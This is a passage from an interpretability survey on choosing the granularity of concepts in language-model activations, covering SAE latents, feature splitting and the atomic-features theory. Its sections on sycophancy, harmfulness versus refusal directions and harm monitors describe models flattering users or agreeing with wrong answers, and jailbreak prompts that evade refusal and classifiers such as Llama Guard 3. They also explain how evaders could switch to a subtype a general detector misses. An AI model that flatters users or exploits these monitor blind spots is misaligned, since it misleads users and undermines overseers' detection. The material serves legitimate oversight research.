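This is 0.99 when $T$ is 7% as long as $A$, and 0.07 when it is 93% as long. So the two directions would separate if the model recognised agreement early and worked out correctness later. Steering would also be selective, because adding $A - T$ pushes the model both towards agreeing and towards a wrong answer. When the user is wrong, both pushes lead to the same reply. When the user is right, they oppose each other, so genuine agreement barely changes.

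On this account, sycophantic agreement is a combination, like "blue square". One could test this by checking whether the difference between the two agreement directions, which is proportional to $T$, matches an ordinary truth direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave the relation to honesty open.

The separation of praise is less surprising, because they added praise to replies regardless of whether the claim was true. But it matters in practice, because a model that stops agreeing with mistakes may still flatter people. In a follow-up, *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), Vennemeyer and colleagues found that most excessive praise is about the user's work, which a model can overpraise without adopting any of the user's opinions.

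Sycophantic agreement divides further. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, gave Llama 3.1 8B science questions that it answered correctly until the user named a wrong answer. They replaced parts of the model's activations with those from the same question without the user's opinion, to see which replacements restored the right answer. The opinion reached the last token of the prompt at around layer 12, while the model began to retrieve its answer only at layer 17. A few attention heads in the earlier layers carried the opinion. Disabling them removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion.

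Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the questions had no lettered options. The same heads also mattered when the user proposed another answer after the model had replied. But when the user only asked something like "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the model's original answer. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the signal for a stated opinion was spread over more heads.

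These divisions don't follow the obvious human categories. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) divides sycophancy into agreeing with a claim, accepting a flawed premise, excessive validation, and changing position from one turn to the next, with "Are you sure?" as an example of the last. A model also changes position when it switches to an answer the user proposes in a second turn, but according to Chen and colleagues it then uses the heads for stated opinions. The use of these heads depends on whether the user names an answer, not on how many turns the conversation has.

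A direction that is too broad can suppress behaviour that overseers want to keep. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) made Llama 3 8B less agreeable using the difference between its average activations for disagreeing and agreeing. For each of 25 topics, the user took one side in some trials and the opposite side in others. Buchan counted a topic as sycophantic if the model usually agreed with both sides.

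On those topics, steering reduced agreement by 89%, from a starting rate of 93%. It also reduced agreement with well-established facts, such as the Earth being round, by 14%, from a starting rate of 96%. A test that included only false claims would have missed this, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

The activations for the two kinds of agreement varied along largely different directions, but the steering direction overlapped equally with both. Buchan concludes that the model distinguishes them in a way that this intervention can't exploit. However, six of the seven sycophantic topics were matters of taste, such as cats versus dogs, so part of the difference in activations may come from the topic, such as pets or the shape of the Earth, rather than the kind of agreement.

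### Harmfulness and refusal

A model can refuse a request without representing it as harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues looked for harmfulness and refusal at different tokens in the prompt. Chat prompts include a few formatting tokens after the user's message. At the last token of the message, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model wrongly refused or complied. At the last formatting token, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

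The harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but adding either one could make the model refuse a harmless request. To separate their effects, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which suggests that the refusal direction does not represent harm.

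For some jailbreak prompts, the model complied even though its activations still grouped with those for harmful requests. A monitor for harmfulness could detect these prompts, which a monitor for refusal would have missed. *HARC* (2026) also finds that the harmfulness and refusal directions are separable, and describes a training method that couples them so that the model refuses more reliably when it recognises harm.

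Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions were more consistent across types of harm than harmfulness directions were. Refusal looks less uniform when it includes requests that a model declines for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared refusal directions for 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, crime, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and the directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest.

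Yet adding any of the 11 directions made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the directions differed mainly in the style of the refusal. This similarity is partly due to strong steering, since the main comparison used settings at which the model refused almost everything. Removing a direction revealed more of a difference. Without the safety direction, the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond its abilities.

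The SAE latents fit both results because many were active in several kinds of refusal, while others were specific to one kind. The shared latents may be enough to predict whether a model will refuse a harmful request, but the specific ones matter if an overseer wants to know why it refused.

As with truth, cosines alone are a poor basis for counting kinds of refusal or harm. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) summarises the activations on a prompt in two ways and derives a direction for harmful intent from each. The two directions were clearly different, but each detected harmful intent in activations summarised the other way, with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99.

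### Do categories of harm share a direction?

Different kinds of harm seem to be represented along nearly the same direction. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe on Llama 3.1 8B for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams, weapons and racial hate. In every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared length of the 55 probe directions. If the probes were equally long and equally similar to one another, the cosine between any two would be at least about 0.95.

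But the probes may share a response to the harmful dataset's style rather than to harm. Each one learned to separate ten harmful questions from ten ordinary instructions taken from a different dataset, so it could succeed by recognising that style, which would be the same for all 55. The highest-scoring words support this suspicion. The probes for weapons and data theft, at nearby layers, had nine of their top ten words in common, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the", so they were not specific to their topics.

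Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, controlled for style by writing matched pairs, such as a plan for growing cannabis indoors and one for growing tomatoes. They made 100 pairs for each of 11 categories and another 100 drawn from all of them. They derived a general harm direction from the mixed set and a separate direction from each category. They then projected the general direction out of each category's direction, leaving a residual specific to that category.

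They added this residual to the activations on harmless requests and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. For some categories the answers changed a great deal, which should not happen if categories differed only in subject matter. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models tested. Several other residuals had little or no effect, so it is unlikely that adding just any vector of that strength would change the answers. The rank order of the categories was nearly the same across models, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

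Models have a general direction for harm, but it omits part of what they treat as harmful. How much it omits depends on the category, so a monitor that reads only this direction may work better for some harms than for others.

The residuals also affected judgement and refusal differently. In Qwen2.5 7B, the residual for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of "harmful" judgements by 60.6 percentage points but led to refusals only 1.0% of the time. The residual for illegal activity raised that share by 5.1 points and led to refusals 7.1% of the time.

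These residuals are not natural units either. The general direction is roughly the average of the 11 category directions, so replacing one category with another would change every residual. The categories come from a dataset that includes political campaigning and tailored financial advice, which reflect company policy as much as any common idea of harm.

The general and specific signals aren't independent. When Park, Jeong and colleagues added a residual at one layer, activations at later layers usually moved towards the general harm direction, more than they did with random directions. A monitor for general harm might therefore miss a specific signal in an early layer but detect it in a later one.

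### Levels chosen for monitoring

Recent monitoring methods differ in how finely they divide harm. At the coarse end, *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) uses one harm direction per layer and tracks how closely a prompt's activation aligns with it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine for harmful prompts stays near zero until about layer 8, then rises to roughly 0.4 or more by the last layers. For harmless prompts, it averages close to zero. The same pattern appeared in four model families and for various kinds of harm. This doesn't establish that one direction is enough, because the share of prompts that don't fit the pattern could still vary a lot between kinds of harm.

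*HarmThoughts* (2026) labels text much more finely, sentence by sentence, in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The labels distinguish sentences that produce harmful content from earlier ones that set aside a safety constraint or justify complying. A monitor that detected the earlier sentences could intervene before the model produced anything harmful. In tests of four pairs of behaviours, the two behaviours in each pair had distinct directions in all four models.

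One method is applied to a user's prompt and the other to a model's reasoning, so their results can't be used to decide between a coarse monitor and a fine one.

### The cost of a wrong level

Suppose that harmful requests fall into five equally common subtypes. A general detector catches 90% of the first four subtypes and 10% of the fifth. Its overall rate is

$$\frac{4 \times 0.90 + 0.10}{5} = 0.74$$

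An overseer might find an average detection rate of 74% adequate and never learn that the detector misses nine in ten cases of one subtype. If that subtype makes up only 4% of harmful requests, the average rises to 87%. But if people who want to avoid detection all switch to that subtype, the detector will catch only 10% of their requests.

Zhao and colleagues found a gap this large when they tested Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to recognise unsafe content, on prompts that had got Qwen2 to comply with harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 classified only 17.8% correctly, while a detector based on Qwen2's own harmfulness representation classified 75% correctly. Absorption can cause the same kind of gap in a latent.

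Five narrow detectors, each catching 90% of its own subtype, would raise the overall rate to 90%. But nobody can build a detector for a subtype they don't know about. Suppose the fifth subtype is unknown, and each of the other four detectors catches 10% of its cases by accident. If the detectors catch cases independently, together they catch $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%, of that subtype. If they all catch the same cases, they catch only 10%, no more than the general detector did.

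Using more narrow detectors also produces more false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, five detectors together flag 4.9% of harmless requests and 55 flag 42%. Keeping the total at 1% would require a stricter threshold for each detector, so each would miss more of its target harm.

Shah and colleagues tried something similar when they combined their 55 probes into one detector by taking the highest score. They tested it on harmful requests from another dataset and on harmless mathematics problems. Its accuracy averaged 0.65 across layers, where guessing would give 0.5, compared with 0.90 for the separate probes on held-out examples of the data they were trained on. Because the probes were nearly identical, we can infer little from this result about how well 55 different detectors would do. But it does show that a long list of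 named harms does not necessarily cover unfamiliar ones.

Overseers can estimate the risk by leaving each known subtype out of training in turn, much as researchers have done with truth probes. The lowest detection rate on an omitted subtype is more informative than the average. For sycophancy, they could train a detector on conversations where users name a wrong answer and test it on ones where users only ask "Are you sure?". Llama handles these two kinds of pressure with different attention heads, so success on the first would give little reason to expect success on the second.

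## Is there a canonical granularity?

If networks had natural units of their own, an overseer wouldn't have to choose between one coarse detector and many fine ones. Many interpretability researchers hope to find such units. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as a canonical set of features that is unique, so every sound analysis of the network would produce the same set; complete, so it leaves out nothing the network represents; and atomic, so none of its features divides into simpler ones.

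Leask and colleagues used stitching experiments and meta-SAEs to argue that SAEs fall short on all three counts. A network could still have canonical units that SAEs fail to recover. A method can also give the same answer every time without having found any units. Principal component analysis, for example, returns the same directions whenever someone runs it on the same data, but hardly anyone takes those directions for the network's own concepts.

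### Do different runs agree?

An SAE's weights start at random values, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160m and the same text, changing only the seed. They paired latents across the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine was at least 0.7 both between the directions that make the two latents fire and between the directions the latents add. Only 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared. Even with nine runs, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

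Song and colleagues report a more encouraging figure of 0.80 and argue that researchers should prioritize consistency. But 0.80 is the average cosine between paired latents, not the share of latents that match. The average would be 0.80 if, for example, 60% of the latents had a perfect counterpart and the rest had one with a cosine of 0.5.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) compared pairs of runs on a Gemini embedding model, which turns a whole text into a single vector.

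| Model | Latents | Share with a counterpart in another run |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini embeddings | 512 | 92% |
| Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | 87% |
| Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | 54% |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% |
| Pythia-160m | 32,768 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% |

The criteria differ, and the one for Pythia and Llama is the strictest. But within the Gemini rows, the share of matching latents falls as the dictionary grows, while their number rises from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856. So larger dictionaries find more reproducible latents, but also more that aren't reproducible.

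Although the GPT-2 average was 75%, most latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between. The latents that rarely reappeared tend to respond to spelling. Automatic descriptions mentioned a substring for 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the stable ones.

Unstable latents don't seem to be pure noise either. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these latents differ from run to run but span much the same subspace. Different runs may produce different axes for the same subspace, as two SAEs might cover the same circle with latents at different angles. The overlap is less striking than it sounds, because the subspace's effective dimension is about 60% of the whole space's, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a typical vector's squared length.

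Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE's loss, which has many local minima. If they are right, the disagreement is weak evidence about whether the network has units of its own.

### When can anyone identify the concepts?

Sparse codes are unique under certain conditions, and Song and colleagues adapt a theorem that states them. Every activation must be an exact sum of at most $k$ directions from a dictionary of $N$. Different sums of $k$ directions must never coincide. The data must also include a suitable set of

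$$k \binom{N}{k}^2$$

examples. Any two dictionaries that fit such data are then identical, apart from the order and scale of their entries.

In a toy problem with 16 features, three of them active at a time, the formula gives 940,800 examples. Song and colleagues used only 50,000, and a TopK SAE with the right settings still recovered the features almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for an ordinary SAE. The condition is stricter than necessary. But for a dictionary of 16,384 latents with 64 active, the formula gives about $10^{363}$ examples. Real SAEs also leave some reconstruction error, and nobody knows the right $N$ or $k$ for a language model, so the theorem gives no guarantee for real SAEs trained on language models. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found ordinary SAEs more consistent than TopK ones.

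Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, ask more generally when activations determine the concepts behind them. They often don't. Suppose a signal is high half the time and low half the time. In one explanation, concept A is present on three-quarters of inputs and, when present, makes the signal high two-thirds of the time, while concept B is present on the rest and always makes it low. In another, concepts C and D are each present on half of the inputs, and C always makes the signal high while D always makes it low. Both explanations predict the same data, but a low signal is equally likely to mean A or B in the first and always means D in the second.

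Under the first explanation, some of the variation is noise, while under the second, all of it comes from differences between concepts. Choosing a level of detail involves a similar decision, because labeling both a beagle and a poodle "dog" means treating the difference between them as noise.

Their main theorem tests uniqueness by comparing two sets of ways to redefine the concepts. One set is compatible with our assumptions about how concepts are distributed, and the other with our assumptions about how concepts produce activations. If the sets share only trivial changes such as relabelling, the data identify the concepts. But if, for example, concepts are independent, normally distributed quantities and activations are a linear function of them, any rotation of the concepts satisfies both assumptions, so no amount of data can single out one set of axes. Assuming sparsity helps because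 rotating a sparse code usually makes it dense. Uniqueness always depends on assumptions like these, and a proof doesn't establish whether a particular network satisfies them.

### What a dictionary leaves out

Each run's set of latents is also incomplete, because it misses interpretable latents that another run finds. Many latents that appear in only one run have clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

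The usual measures of quality can hide such gaps. Researchers often replace a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and check how much worse the model predicts text. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* points out that an SAE with only 50%, or even 10%, of a model's features might raise the loss by just a fraction of a unit. That can still be a large setback, since going from a loss of 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more progress than going from 4.5 to 5.0.

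### The atomic theory

The most developed case for canonical units is the theory that Peng and colleagues propose. They start from a postulate about a model's representation $f(x)$ of an input $x$:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

The $M$ directions $a_i$ are the atoms. At most $K$ of the strengths $z_i(x)$ are positive on any input, and small groups of atoms never come close to cancelling out, so the activation determines which atoms are present. An atom is defined as a member of an economical dictionary, and its meaning need not be simple.

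Their first theorem shows that, if the inputs are varied enough, no other dictionary can describe all of them exactly with fewer than $K$ active entries. The original is the only dictionary of its size that uses $K$, and any smaller one needs at least $2K$ active entries on some inputs. The computer program Lean has checked the theory's proofs, so the open question is whether the postulate describes real models.

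"Varied enough" is a demanding condition because every combination of $K$ atoms has to occur, in many different proportions. For coloured shapes, some inputs would have to be both red and blue, and others faintly blue but strongly square. The uniqueness theorem therefore doesn't apply to them, and the nine combined latents aren't a counterexample, even though they need one active latent where the separate colours and shapes need two. The theorem doesn't apply to hierarchies either, because if every beagle is a dog, "beagle" never occurs without "dog".

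A separate theorem covers families of one parent and two children. It says that a large enough SAE will have a latent that fires on the parent's cases and one for each child's. But it doesn't fix the directions. For a parent direction $p$ with strength $z_p$ and a child direction $c$ with strength $z_c$,

$$z_p\, p + z_c\, c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\, p + z_c\,(c - \lambda p)$$

for any $\lambda \ge 0$. The same latents fire on the same inputs on both sides, yet the child's direction is different. Even if the theory is right, then, a researcher who wants to steer with "beagle" has many equally valid directions to choose from. Absorption corresponds to a negative $\lambda$, which Peng and colleagues rule out by assuming that a child can be stronger than its parent.

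### Predictions and tests

Nobody can train an SAE with room for every atom, so the theory needs to say what smaller ones learn. According to what Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, an SAE with $m$ latents and the right number active will recover every atom whose frequency $p_i$ satisfies

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

where the atoms are numbered from most to least common and $C$ is a constant. In words, an atom has to be common compared with everything that doesn't fit in the dictionary.

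They give the example of a person with a very small vocabulary who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. The word "sidewalktree" would be useful until the person had to describe a tree on its own, which would take a second word meaning "without the sidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better.

The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall as $i^{-1.5}$, a dictionary has to be eight times larger to guarantee recovery of twice as many atoms. If the exponent is 1 or less, the guarantee covers almost no atoms until the dictionary is nearly as large as the full list of atoms. Michaud and colleagues' measurements on Gemma Scope gave exponents below 1, so the guarantee may not apply to language models at all. In simulations, though, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

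Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on embeddings from two models, Gemini and Nemotron, using about 90 million texts and SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Latents in a small SAE persist in every larger one | 73% (Gemini) and 69% (Nemotron) of the latents in SAEs of size 4,096 had a match in all five larger ones |
| SAEs trained on different text share latents | 26% to 59% matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components |
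| Large SAEs have latents for both parents and children | Average recovery was best at 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level of three hierarchies |

The hierarchies were first letters and two-letter prefixes, continents and countries, and six ranks of biological classification. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that larger dictionaries only split broad latents into narrower ones.

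These results are weaker evidence that the persistent latents are atoms. Two latents counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. If a parent latent's direction is $p$ and a child latent's is $p + c$, with $p$ and $c$ perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity between parent and child is 0.71. A latent for "dog" could therefore count as persisting because it matched a latent for "beagle". Peng and colleagues also matched latents by when they fire, which guards against this, and 60% and 66% still persisted. But a latent can persist and still be divisible. A more direct test would be to train a meta-SAE on the persistent latents and see whether it decomposes them.

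They did roughly the reverse by writing latents from small SAEs as sums of latents from the largest. One latent in the Gemini SAE of size 4,096 combined the word "transform", the Transformers franchise and electrical transformers. The method assumes that the largest SAE's latents are the basic units.

All of these tests used embedding models, which summarize a finished text in a single vector. A chatbot's activations also have to help produce its next word, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing those activations next.

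### Why a parent can disappear and come back

One of the theory's more surprising claims is that a broad latent lost to splitting should return in a larger dictionary. Peng and colleagues found examples of this with first letters. In the Gemini SAE with 512 latents, the best latent for "starts with a" fired on 96% of words starting with "ab". The best latent fired on only 24% of these words in the SAE with 2,048 latents, but on 95% in the one with 131,072.

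They explain this with an example in which a dog's activation is $p + d$ and a cat's is $p + c$, where $p$ is the component that pets share.

- With one latent for the family, the SAE learns $p$ plus a little of each child, and the latent fires on every pet.
- With two, it learns $p + d$ and $p + c$. No latent fires on pets in general, so the parent seems to have gone.
- With three, it can learn $p$, $d$ and $c$ separately, and the parent is back.

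After the last step, the SAE uses two active latents to represent each dog instead of one. If it can use only a few latents per input, the extra one has to displace a latent for something else, so the combined latents may remain the better choice however large the dictionary gets.

Sparsity therefore matters as much as size, and in the main experiments the two changed together. SAEs with up to 4,096 latents had 32 active, those with 8,192 to 32,768 had 64, and the two largest had 128. When Peng and colleagues retrained some of the smaller SAEs with 128 active latents, the dip disappeared. This change made the codes less sparse, although they describe it as increasing the sparsity.

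The parent apparently went missing because the SAEs had too few active latents, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that a low L0 mixes features together. It also means that the parent's return says little about size, because the largest SAEs had more active latents too. (The retraining covered sizes 512, 4,096 and 32,768, but not the 2,048 that shows the gap so clearly.)

When Peng and colleagues retrained the Gemini SAE of size 4,096 with more active latents and compared it with the same larger SAEs as before, the share of its latents that persisted fell from 73% to 59%. This result fits poorly with the theory, whose theorems use the same $K$ for dictionaries of every size. But the comparison didn't quite meet that condition, because three of the five larger SAEs still had only 64 active latents.

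The theory also offers an alternative explanation of feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that true features come in tight clusters, such as the many latents for San Francisco. Peng and colleagues think that these latents point in similar directions because they all contain the same atom, and that the similarity should vanish in an SAE with enough latents and enough of them active. Among the Gemini latents for words starting with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 at an SAE size of 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072. Nobody has run this test on the San Francisco latents.

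### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith doubts that such units exist. In the post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith separates two claims that are often confused. The weak claim is that networks represent some features as directions, and Smith thinks the evidence for it is good. The strong claim is that the whole network is made up of such directions. Finding many features that are represented as directions is only weak evidence for the strong claim. For instance, that models have a direction for refusal doesn't guarantee that they have one for lying.

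In a reply below the post, Smith defines an atom as a direction in activation space with a specific function in the model. If the strong hypothesis is true, any mechanism in the network should break down usefully into atoms, so a mechanism that is hard to describe this way is evidence against the hypothesis. Smith also warns against rescuing the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely.

Claude's character count looks like a mechanism of this sort, because the attention heads act on the curve as a whole and no single direction represents 42 characters. Peng and colleagues reply that atoms can produce curves if their strengths are correlated, and they recover curves for dates and colours from small sets of latents. But this doesn't show that the model computes with the atoms rather than the curve.

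Smith has since written that the post should have been more confident. The results on embedding models are newer evidence against Smith's view, but they concern which latents SAEs recover, while Smith's definition also requires each direction to have a function.

### Four rules for choosing a level

Researchers can choose a level of granularity without settling whether atoms exist. They could prefer the shortest description, the concepts different observers would agree on, the directions the model uses, or whatever an overseer needs.

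**Shortest description.** Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a network's activations to a friend in two parts: the SAE's code for each token, and the decoder that turns the code back into activations. The sender transmits the decoder only once, so with enough data its cost hardly matters. For each token, the sender has to say which latents are active and how strongly. With $D$ latents in the dictionary and $B$ bits for each strength, this takes at most about

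$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. A GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needs $65 \times (7 + 14.6)$, or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 neurons takes 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens would have an L0 of 1 and need about 2,006 bits. (The paper gives 13,993, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The SAE's description is shortest, although it is also the only one of the three that loses information.

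Under this rule, doubling the dictionary adds one bit per active latent, so for this SAE it is worthwhile only if L0 falls from 65 to about 62 at the same accuracy. On images of handwritten digits, the dictionary that gave the shortest description had latents for pen strokes. Wider, sparser dictionaries had latents for nearly whole digits, and narrower ones had latents for small fragments.

The rule also determines when a combination of properties should have its own latent. Suppose two properties each occur on 10% of inputs. If they are independent, encoding them with one latent each takes 0.94 bits per input on average, while using separate latents for "both", "only the first" and "only the second" takes 0.95. Splitting therefore takes slightly more bits, even though it lowers L0. If the two properties occur together on 8% of inputs, one latent each still takes 0.94 bits but the three separate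 latents take 0.69, so the combination should have its own latent.

Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the best code for a hierarchy keeps both levels. If 40% of inputs contain an animal and 10% contain a bird, encoding whether there is an animal, and then whether it is a bird only if there is one, takes 1.30 bits per input on average. Using separate latents for birds and for all other animals takes 1.35.

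**Agreement between observers.** Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one observer's concept must be expressible in another's terms. (Their "latents" are hidden variables in a model of the world, not SAE entries.) Two observers make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different hidden variables. A variable $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

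- *Mediation*: once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent.
- *Redundancy*: $X_1$ alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$, and so is $X_2$.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium roughly meets both conditions. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to estimate it, and distant chunks share no other information.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if the first observer's variable is natural, it is a function of any variable that the second could use to explain the link between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Only natural variables have this property, because the second observer could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as the explanation, so the first observer's variable must be computable from each. The result still holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

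This rule can pick out a level. Let $X_1$ be a dog's head and $X_2$ its tail. If each reveals the breed, and they have nothing else in common, then the breed is natural. "Dog" isn't, because heads and tails are still correlated through breed once we know the animal is a dog. If tails were the same in every breed, "dog" would be natural instead. If a tail only makes some breeds more likely than others, there may be no natural variable. Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents don't always exist. One would expect them to be missing when a concept has no gap between its levels. Natural latents are more likely to exist where scales separate, as when part of a system's state lasts for a long time while the rest is quickly scrambled.

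**Use by the model.** A third rule is to keep whatever the model's behaviour depends on. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable latents from GPT-2's reconstructed activations, then sets of unstable latents four times as large, because unstable latents fire rarely. Removing the stable latents harmed the model's predictions much more. They also built new dictionaries from the most stable latents of many runs. After brief tuning, the new dictionaries reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary SAEs.

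This favours stable latents over unstable ones, but it doesn't identify a single level, since the Golden Gate Bridge latent and the transit infrastructure latent both changed what Claude wrote. In Ying and colleagues' steering experiments, whether a truth direction helped seemed to depend on the task. A latent can also matter a great deal on a few inputs but barely change the average loss.

**The overseer's purpose.** Greenspan and colleagues hold that a feature is relevant only with respect to a particular observable and an acceptable error. A feature that is irrelevant to grammar may be essential for predicting deception. People choose names in a similar way, with birdwatchers naming the species where others say "bird".

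These rules can give different answers about the same latent. For example, a latent might fire when a model flatters a user who claims to have a doctorate. Adding it to the GPT-2 dictionary above would add 0.00375 bits to the description of each token, because the dictionary is longer. If it replaces two latents each time it fires, it saves about 21.6 bits. It therefore has to fire on at least one token in 5,800 to be worth including. Such flattery is surely rarer than that, so the shortest description would leave the latent out.

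The result of testing for agreement between observers depends on how long the flattery lasts. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two replies in one conversation, a steady habit of flattery might be visible in both, but a single lie in one reply can't be determined from the other. The latent would pass a test of causal use if changing it changed the flattery. An overseer worried about bad medical advice would want the latent even if it fired once in a million conversations.

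For monitoring, the overseer's purpose has to come first, because the other rules don't account for how much harm a behaviour does. Those rules are still useful as checks, because an overseer can't monitor a distinction that the model doesn't make, and a latent that disappears when the random seed changes is a poor basis for an alarm.

### Matching the tool to the network

Greenspan and colleagues think a tool's explicit cutoff should match the network's implicit one, which is the finest structure the network has learned. The tool's cutoff can be coarser if someone wants a coarser description, but a finer cutoff may divide things that the network doesn't.

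The implicit cutoff is hard to find. Greenspan and colleagues suggest looking for a sudden drop in how much of a network's variation successive directions explain, and treating the low-variance directions after it as noise. This risks discarding rare behaviour. A direction that reaches strength 10 on one token in a million has a variance of about 0.0001, while constant jitter of size 0.1 has a variance of 0.01, so a cutoff based on variance would discard the rare signal well before the jitter.

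Agreement between seeds could also indicate whether a network has a finest level, since the latents that a larger dictionary adds beyond that level might not reproduce between runs. In the Gemini SAEs, increasing the dictionary from 4,096 to 32,768 latents added about 14,300 matches between runs. About half of the 28,672 extra latents were therefore still reproducible, so there was no sign of a limit at that size.

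Choosing a scale is easier in physics, where distance defines what counts as small. To remove fine detail from a magnet, physicists average over neighbouring atoms. They can also justify a particular cutoff, which they call a regulator, for example because their theory holds only at low energies. There is no agreed equivalent for neural networks. Two things could be close because they are adjacent tokens, are related in meaning, or get similar responses from the network, and each definition gives a different way to average. Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that a poor choice could produce a coarse description that is harder to understand than the original.

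They don't expect a network to have one canonical scheme either. Language models organize information both by length of context and by patterns of correlation among features, and the two orderings need not agree. Dictionary size is a setting that affects what a tool can resolve, not a scale in their sense. A network could therefore have a different finest level under each ordering, and an overseer would still have to decide which ordering matters for the behaviour in question.
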